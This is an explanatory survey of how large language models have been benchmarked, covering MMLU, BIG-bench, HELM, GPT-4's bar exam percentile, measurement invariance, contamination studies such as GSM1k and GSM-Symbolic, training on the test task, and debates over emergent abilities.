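Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately abandoned the practice of drawing training and test items from the same distribution. They pointed out that fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available, and that nobody could learn the whole law from practice questions. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model, on about 2,000 extra law questions, it answered only 32.8% of the law test correctly. Training it on 1.6 million legal case summaries before fine-tuning raised this to 36.1%.

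The first results, with GPT-4's score from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) added for comparison, were:

| Test-taker | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 13-billion-parameter version | 26.0% |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 175-billion-parameter version | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on other question sets | 48.9% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% |
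| Experts, estimated | 89.8% |

The expert figure is a rough estimate. For subjects based on a real exam, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score where they could find it, and they made an educated guess for the rest. Only the largest GPT-3 model scored clearly above chance, the kind of sudden improvement that researchers later called an emergent ability.

GPT-3's knowledge was uneven. It answered 69% of the questions on US foreign policy correctly but only 26% of those on college chemistry. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could state the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also scored higher on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics, but that difference could be due to chance. Some subjects have only about 100 test questions, which gives a standard error of almost five points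 at this accuracy.

MMLU became the standard test for language models, but the leading models soon had similarly high scores. According to Wang and colleagues, most of those released in the first half of 2024 scored 86% to 87%, hardly better than GPT-4 a year earlier. Some questions were also faulty, which lowers the highest score a model can fairly reach. Wang and colleagues built a replacement, MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options per question. They dropped the MMLU questions that at least five of eight small models had answered correctly, and expert reviewers removed faulty ones. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro.

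### BIG-bench and HELM

Anyone could submit a task to BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, along with a written case for why the capability was important to measure. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the benchmark's purpose as probing language models and extrapolating their future capabilities. Its organisers thought existing benchmarks went out of date too quickly and could not reveal unexpected abilities. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions produced 204 tasks, in fields from linguistics and physics to software development and film recommendation.

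The tasks used different metrics, so the organisers put them on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}}$$

"Low" is a raw score that counts as poor on the task, and "high" is one that counts as very good. If these are 25% and 100% on a four-option task, a model that gets 40% right has a normalised score of 20. In 2022, the best models averaged below 20 across all tasks, while human experts would be expected to come close to 100.

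*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models came to beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-Bench tasks. Researchers then made a harder subset, BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they excluded every task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater, as well as tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that software could not check by multiple choice or exact match. Twenty-three tasks remained, such as working out dates and evaluating expressions like "(not True) or False". The selection thus depended largely on convenience and on where the models of 2022 still fell short of the average rater.

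Developers also chose their own tests and conditions, a problem that HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, addressed. HELM tests models on scenarios, each of which combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. Liang and colleagues found that before HELM, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios. Two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, were tested on none of the same datasets in their original papers. The HELM team started from a list of possible uses, chose which ones to test and stated what was missing, including every language other than English.

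They ran 30 models on the same prompts, each with five solved examples, and raised the average coverage to 96.0%. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration (whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, but on one classification task, choosing studies for a systematic review, it got only 40.8% right, while several other models got 97.5%. The additional metrics showed weaknesses that accuracy had hidden. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% when scored on its worst result across small changes such as typing errors.

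### How an average can reverse a ranking

A single score for many subjects depends on how much each subject counts. MMLU's overall accuracy gives every question equal weight, so a subject with more questions counts more. Sühr and colleagues note that the test has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Take two invented models:

| | Chemistry | Law | Average over questions | Average over the two fields |
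|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 64.4% | 75% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 67.1% | 60% |

The first average for model A is

$$\frac{303 \times 0.90 + 1763 \times 0.60}{303 + 1763} \approx 0.644$$

B scores higher if every question counts equally, because law has almost six times as many questions, but A scores 15 points higher if the two fields count equally. Counting every question equally suits someone who expects questions in the same proportions as the test, but MMLU's proportions depend largely on which questions students could find online.

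The choice does not always matter this much. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% across all questions and 44.2% when MMLU's four broad groups of subjects (humanities, social sciences, STEM and other) were weighted equally. For UnifiedQA, the figures are 48.9% and 49.3%. Rankings can change when models have similar overall scores but different strengths.

Sühr and colleagues use the numbers of law and chemistry questions to question whether the average score can measure intelligence. There is no obvious reason why law questions should measure general intelligence better than chemistry questions, and it would be strange to conclude that a model became more intelligent because its developers trained it on legal questions. They accept the average as a way to rank models on this test.

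### From accuracy on a task to general intelligence

The makers of MNIST and ImageNet had presented them as datasets for assessing accuracy. Sühr and colleagues contrast this with later papers, some of which claimed more for existing benchmarks than their makers had:

| Benchmark | What its makers set out to do | Later description |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2020 | measure knowledge acquired in pretraining | a measure of "general intelligence" (Wang and colleagues, 2024) |
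| BIG-bench, 2022 | probe models and extrapolate their capabilities | a test of "general reasoning" (Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 2022 | collect tasks on which models trailed human raters | both of the above |

The later descriptions appear in papers introducing harder versions of the same tests. Wang and colleagues wrote that developers were aiming for expert-level intelligence, meaning performance at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. They listed MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and ARC (a set of school science questions) among the popular measures of "such general intelligence". Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, called BIG-bench and its harder subset the de facto standard tests of general reasoning.

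The change was less sudden than this comparison suggests. GLUE already had "General Language Understanding" in its name in 2018, and ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge. In places, Hendrycks and colleagues also described MMLU as testing more than knowledge, writing that a high score would require "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability". The claimed abilities became broader, and authors more readily treated scores as measures of them.

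Kazemi and colleagues justify their description by saying that BIG-Bench Hard covers many skills, including logic, arithmetic, causal judgement and humour. A variety of tasks is better evidence of a general ability than one task, but each task must still require the skill it is supposed to test, and they report that some do not. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can score well by guessing. Leading models eventually passed 90%, and developers stopped reporting the test. Prompting had removed the large training sets from which models learned such cues, but the test could still contain them.

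Researchers were more cautious about what a high score meant when Gururaja and colleagues asked them directly. Some of those interviewed in late 2022 and early 2023 described language processing as "solved", and one said text classification had been solved in 2020. When the interviewers asked what this meant, most said that a dataset could be solved but the underlying problem rarely or never could.

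### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

Exams written for people seemed to offer a more meaningful standard. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (December 2022) gave GPT-3.5 a complete practice version of the multiple-choice section of the US bar exam. With the best prompt and settings they tried, it got 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They expected a language model to pass this section soon.

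Three months later, OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on dozens of exams, among them these:

| Exam | Score | Reported percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 163 | about 88th |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school admission | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | about 54th |
| AP English Literature, for high-school students | 2 of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
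| Codeforces, programming contests | rating of 392 | below 5th |

OpenAI did no training specifically for the exams in its GPT-4 report. It used one set of exams to choose its prompts and reported results on others. OpenAI claimed "human-level performance" on most of the exams but also said that GPT-4 is less capable than people in many real-world situations. GPT-3.5 scored 213 on the bar exam, at about the 10th percentile.

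A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that the 90th percentile was too high because it matched results from Illinois exams held in February. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers tend to score lower. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
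|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | not estimated |
| July test-takers | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | slightly below the 50th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's score of 298 is the same in every row. The last row draws on the summary of Martínez's analysis in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which also notes that GPT-4 did much better on multiple choice than on the written parts. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez suggested comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is supposed to show how it compares with an actual lawyer. The researchers who made the original estimate reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

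Martínez corrected the comparison group, but GPT-4 would still pass the exam. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, calls the result impressive because parts of the exam require drafting memos about complex situations. But it argues that passing once gives limited insight into how a model would handle real legal problems.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

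An exam score supports broader conclusions about people because test developers have studied how people's answers relate to the ability being tested. Sühr and colleagues argue that this evidence does not automatically apply to language models. They compare giving a model a human test to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

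Psychologists often describe the relation between a trait and the answer to a test item with a factor equation:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is the scored answer to item $i$, and $\xi$ is the trait, such as open-mindedness, which nobody can observe directly. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the item's baseline. The factor loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the answer varies with the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers estimate the loadings from many people's answers.

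To compare a trait across groups, the test needs measurement invariance:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$F$ is the distribution of answers, $y$ a level of the trait and $g$ a group. The equation means that people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group. A mathematics question with a rare English word would violate this if native speakers got it right more often than people equally good at mathematics who had learned English later. In practice, researchers estimate the factor equation separately for each group and check whether the baselines and loadings match. A weaker form of invariance requires only the loadings to match.

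Sühr and colleagues tried this with a standard personality questionnaire. They gave it to GPT-4 100 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and compared the loadings with published ones from 470 people. One item, which should reflect open-mindedness, asks how far the respondent agrees with being "inventive" and finding "clever ways to do things". Its loadings on the five traits in the questionnaire were:

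| Trait | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With standardised scores, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item ($0.60^2$) but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's ($0.25^2$). GPT-4's answers are related to neuroticism about as strongly as to open-mindedness. Either the item means something different for GPT-4, or the five human traits do not describe how its answers vary. Either way, the item cannot be used to measure GPT-4's open-mindedness.

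Comparing average scores could easily miss this. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item. Half the items are worded in the opposite direction, so the scorer converts those 4s to 2s, and the model's average is 3. Human averages on this questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person even though its answers did not depend on the questions.

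The experiment treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population of people, which Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 always answered them the same way. The experiment is also limited to personality, where no answer is right or wrong. Bar exam answers can be marked correct regardless of who or what produced them, so the score is still a valid count of correct answers even if invariance fails. Without invariance, however, the score cannot establish that a model has the same underlying legal ability as a person with that score.

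Comparing models with people can be useful even if the two share no trait, as Sühr and colleagues accept. Human scores show how difficult the questions are and whether people can answer them. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is easier to interpret knowing that untrained crowd workers got 34.5% and that experts might get about 90%. Someone who needs answers to questions like those on the exam can also compare the scores directly, without a theory of how people or models produce their answers.

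Such comparisons can even show where a model's scores don't follow the pattern seen in people. GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile of graduate-school applicants on GRE Verbal, but at most the 22nd percentile of high-school students on AP English Literature. In a person, the first result would be a good reason to expect a high score on the second exam.

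## Scores when the training data are unknown, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4's bar exam score helps predict its result on the next bar exam only if the model had not learned the answers in training. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most leading developers keep their training data secret. Much of that data comes from the web, where the questions of public tests such as MMLU and the coding test SWE-bench are freely available. From 2023, researchers therefore studied models' behaviour to try to work out how the models had achieved their scores.

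A high score can have three sources. The first is contamination, when the model recalls test items from its training data. The second is training on the test task, when developers use their knowledge of the kind of task being tested but no actual test items. For instance, they might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. The third is skill that carries over to new questions. The sources overlap, since practice is also a normal way to acquire a skill.

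Developers can check for copied test questions by searching their training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders have to look for signs that a model has memorized the questions. One sign is word-for-word reproduction, which Ruder, in a 2024 newsletter, reported for some Aquila2 and Qwen models on two mathematics tests. Another is a sharp drop in accuracy on questions newer than the training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a comparison in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Practice for a test leaves no copied text behind, so researchers detect it by giving every model the same practice and checking whether one model's advantage disappears. To show that a skill carries over, they need new questions, preferably in more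 than one format.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, became the standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all word problems that can be solved with basic arithmetic. By mid-2024 the top models scored over 95%. To find out how much of this came from memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new test, GSM1k, to the same specification, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

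Annotators at the data company Scale AI each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones needing the same number of steps, without help from a language model. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price he must sell them at to make $24. Other annotators solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

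Recht's new images had turned out slightly harder than the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of their new problems with GSM8K's in three ways, and found the new ones no harder and perhaps a little easier. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older language models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both tests.

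The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, though a summary by Scale Labs gives the largest drop as 13 points. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that gets about 55% right, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is roughly two points. A small drop in one model could therefore be due to chance, but chance can't explain the same drop in nearly every model in a family.

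Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped by six points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, so they favoured the explanation that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test.

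They also tested whether memory explained the drops, using the average log-probability that a model gives to each character of the GSM8K test set:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the next piece of text, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on step-by-step solutions, which may have taught it GSM8K's style of reasoning without the questions. Scores can be inflated this way even when no test items have leaked. The Llemma models assigned the test set a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K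 problems in the training data. They still had almost no drop, so a few leaked items do not necessarily raise a score.

### New names and numbers

Writing a thousand problems by hand is slow. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, most of them at Apple, instead turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, which gave 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a version called NoOp in which each problem contains a statement that should not affect the answer. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples. Some of the results, in per cent:

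| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one cause. More broadly, they hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

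In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to the statistics Mirzadeh's team had used. Mirzadeh's team had treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, which made most of the drops significant. But a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of more than three points. When Ivanova's team allowed for this, the difference was significant for four of the 25 models, of which three did worse on the new versions and one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but do not think that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point.

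One can also judge the drop by treating the original questions as one more version of the test. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 new versions had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and its original score was 1.7 standard deviations above their average, which is not very unusual. Phi-2's original score was 3.3 standard deviations above its average on the new versions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

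The new problems also contained larger numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. Its template allows only totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in plain addition and used this to estimate that it would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference equals most of the model's overall drop, but it comes from a single template.

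Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and separated the two effects. For each model they fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_t$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, $\gamma$ measures how many digits the numbers in the problem have in total, and $u_t$ allows each template to have its own difficulty. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the model does worse on new versions than the size of the numbers can explain. Without the term for the numbers, the change was significant for 8 of the 20 models. With it, the change was no longer significant for four of those eight.

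Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, so its errors were evidently in calculation rather than in setting up the problems. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral than patterns learned from the training data. With only 100 original questions, their test could easily miss a drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may have relied on memorization a little. The results do not support a general statement about language models, because all 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

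### A statement that should not matter

The drops on NoOp were far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

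Some statements added as distractions are not clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new NoOp test of GPT-4o and two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting statement for each of 945 problems. Accuracy on these dropped by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which statements were irrelevant and accepted only 117. It rejected, for example, a remark that referees had later changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which a careful reader might well take into account. It accepted a remark that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On the accepted problems, the models' accuracy fell by between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

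GPT-4o was in the original study, so progress since 2024 cannot explain its recovery. Ambiguous wording probably caused much of its original drop. With 117 problems, the test could miss a loss of three or four points, but it would detect a loss of 30. The filter may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. A second model's judgments of the same statements often differed, and it accepted 36% of them. Some of the 2024 errors were plain mistakes. For example, when a problem gave current prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview took 10% off the bill.

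### Practice on the same kind of task

Fresh questions reveal whether a model has memorised particular test items, but a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on fresh questions too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such training matters. They do not regard it as cheating. From late 2023, developers began to mention it openly in their reports. Some added instructions and answers to the pretraining data, StableLM 2's developers rewrote text to look more like question answering, and Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose their mix of data partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

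The study covers 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. They range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the computing power behind each as six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would have used about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. They then split the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

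$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is computing power, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. The model only guesses until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c_e$, after which accuracy rises linearly with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The main quantity is $\theta$, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with equal computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

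Next, they trained all 56 models further on the same data for each test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems, with three passes through each set. Many of the older models rose from chance-level scores to far above chance, while the newer ones improved little. After this training, $\theta$ was small and not statistically significant on either test.

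That result fits the idea that the newer models had trained on more practice data, but they also differ from the older ones in other ways. So Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced the same gap on purpose. They copied each older model above a minimum size and trained only the copies, using one pass through the practice data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the team trained both groups further on practice data, the difference disappeared again.

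They also changed the format of the questions. HellaSwag and ARC normally have no lettered options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each complete answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the team listed the same answers as options A to D, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, and equal practice removed the lead. Dropping the letters from MMLU removed the lead there too. Memory of the test questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU probably came from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more.

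For GSM8K, that interpretation is less convincing. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the test format, so much of the 19-point lead may have been real skill that the older models then acquired too. The experiment shows where the lead probably came from, but the newer models may still have been better at solving such problems at release.

After equal practice, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Llama 2 and Pythia at equal computing power, and every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same when matched this way. The apparent gain in accuracy at equal computing power since November 2023 shrank to a sixth of its original size.

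To apply the fix, evaluators need enough suitable practice data, which many tests lack, and the computing power and permission to train every model. They may still be unable to match practice that a developer gave its model on private data. The adjusted score suits a company that wants to adapt a model to its own work and needs to know how good it will be after more training, but someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs the unadjusted score.

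### Whether equal practice makes tests agree

If uneven preparation for benchmarks distorts model rankings, preparing every model equally should make rankings from different benchmarks more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained every model separately on each benchmark's training set before testing it, which produced 1,464 trained models.

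They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average $\tau$ was 0.51, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. After equal practice, the average was 0.74, or agreement on about 87% of pairs. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.56 to 0.82. Agreement between the benchmark rankings and rankings by how well models predict ordinary new text also rose, from 0.47 to 0.73.

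These results are evidence that models' scores on individual tests differ partly because of preparation and partly because of a more general underlying difference between the models. They apply to models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and to benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also excluded six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Evaluators cannot use the method as it stands on the hardest recent tests, which have a few hundred expert questions and no training set.

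### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The threshold $c_e$ in the regression allows for sudden improvements like that of the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the ability. They suggested that further growth might bring more such abilities, which made emergence important to anyone forecasting what the next model could do.

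In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth improvement. Exact match is a metric of the first kind because it gives no credit for a nearly right answer.

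Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is $p^{10}$:

| Each step right | Average steps right out of 10 | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

If larger models improve steadily from 50% to 99% accuracy on each step, their exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 problems, the model at 50% would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. Counting correct steps would show that it gets about half of them right.

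One objection is that people usually want the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a jump in exact match is a real jump in usefulness even if some underlying ability improves smoothly. A smooth measure could still help forecast the jump, but only if it is closely related to exact match. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the two correlated poorly on a word-unscrambling task. The researchers used a measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, the number of pieces of text that would have to change to turn the model's answer into the right one. It improved with model size at first and then levelled off.

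Some jumps also persist under continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models to add numbers from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure of error, the results fell into a good cluster and a bad one, with little in between. Whether a single model succeeds therefore depends partly on its random starting point, and a larger model may simply be more likely to land in the good cluster. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also finds that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but not all.

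MMLU is another exception. Each answer is a single letter, so there are no probabilities of separate steps to multiply. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues followed Schaeffer and colleagues' recommendation and replaced accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the correct answer. Performance still improved sharply between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations.

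Practice explained much more of this jump. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about $6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computing power accounted for 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after it. The smaller models had evidently known some of the answers, or been able to learn to give them quickly, but could not yet handle lettered options, so their earlier scores were a poor measure of what they knew. Practice lowered the threshold but did not remove it, and the developers of a new model may not know in advance which tasks it has practised enough.

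### Hidden questions, new questions and contests

The most direct defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret, as DARPA's referee did. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. But to test a commercial model, they had to send the questions to its developer's servers. They believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but held back a few problems in case they were wrong.

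Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. Truong and colleagues note that a company may run a private test while selling services to the developers it ranks, and that outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair or measure what they are said to measure. They recommend keeping the questions and answers secret but publishing the test's purpose, its scoring method and the evidence that its scores measure what they should. The example they recommend following is the SAT, the US college admission exam, whose makers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

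Regularly renewed questions need less secrecy, because a model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page describes a test that takes its problems from recent mathematics competitions and now has 1,734 items. Someone has to keep supplying new problems, and judges have to mark the written proofs. Contests also vary in difficulty, so a higher score this year may reflect easier problems. Evaluators therefore have to run old and new models on the same set to measure progress. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic can generate endless new items with little effort, but these are only small variations on the original problems.

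Timed competitions go further by setting a new task and having many teams attempt it at once, before anyone can publish the answers. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue for them in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They think evaluators should treat a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model, and should aim for procedures they can repeat with new tasks rather than fixed tests they can rerun. However, nobody can later give the same unseen contest to a newer model. A contest also ranks teams along with their models, so a win may depend heavily on the people. All but one of the authors work for Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, and the other did this work while there.

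Their own cases show that leakage also occurs in contests. In a Kaggle competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had generated the signals at a slightly lower numerical precision than the background, which was enough to tell the two classes apart. In an earthquake prediction competition, a few teams gained an advantage from a research paper that described the hidden test data.

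Keeping a test secret or regularly replacing its questions does not stop developers from training models on the same kind of task. A developer who knows that a test uses competition mathematics can train a model on decades of old contests, and the model will then do better on next year's problems too. That is a real improvement for someone who wants competition problems solved. Finding out whether the training also makes the model better at other mathematics requires a different kind of test.

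## Expert questions and long tasks, 2023 to 2026

New or secret questions can still be too easy. By mid-2024, MMLU and GSM8K were saturated. Some researchers responded by asking specialists to write questions that other well-educated people could not answer. Others gave models whole tasks, such as repairing a program, and had software check the results. These tasks take a person from minutes to many hours.

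### Questions that a web search does not answer

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in 2023. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. A second specialist answered each draft question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

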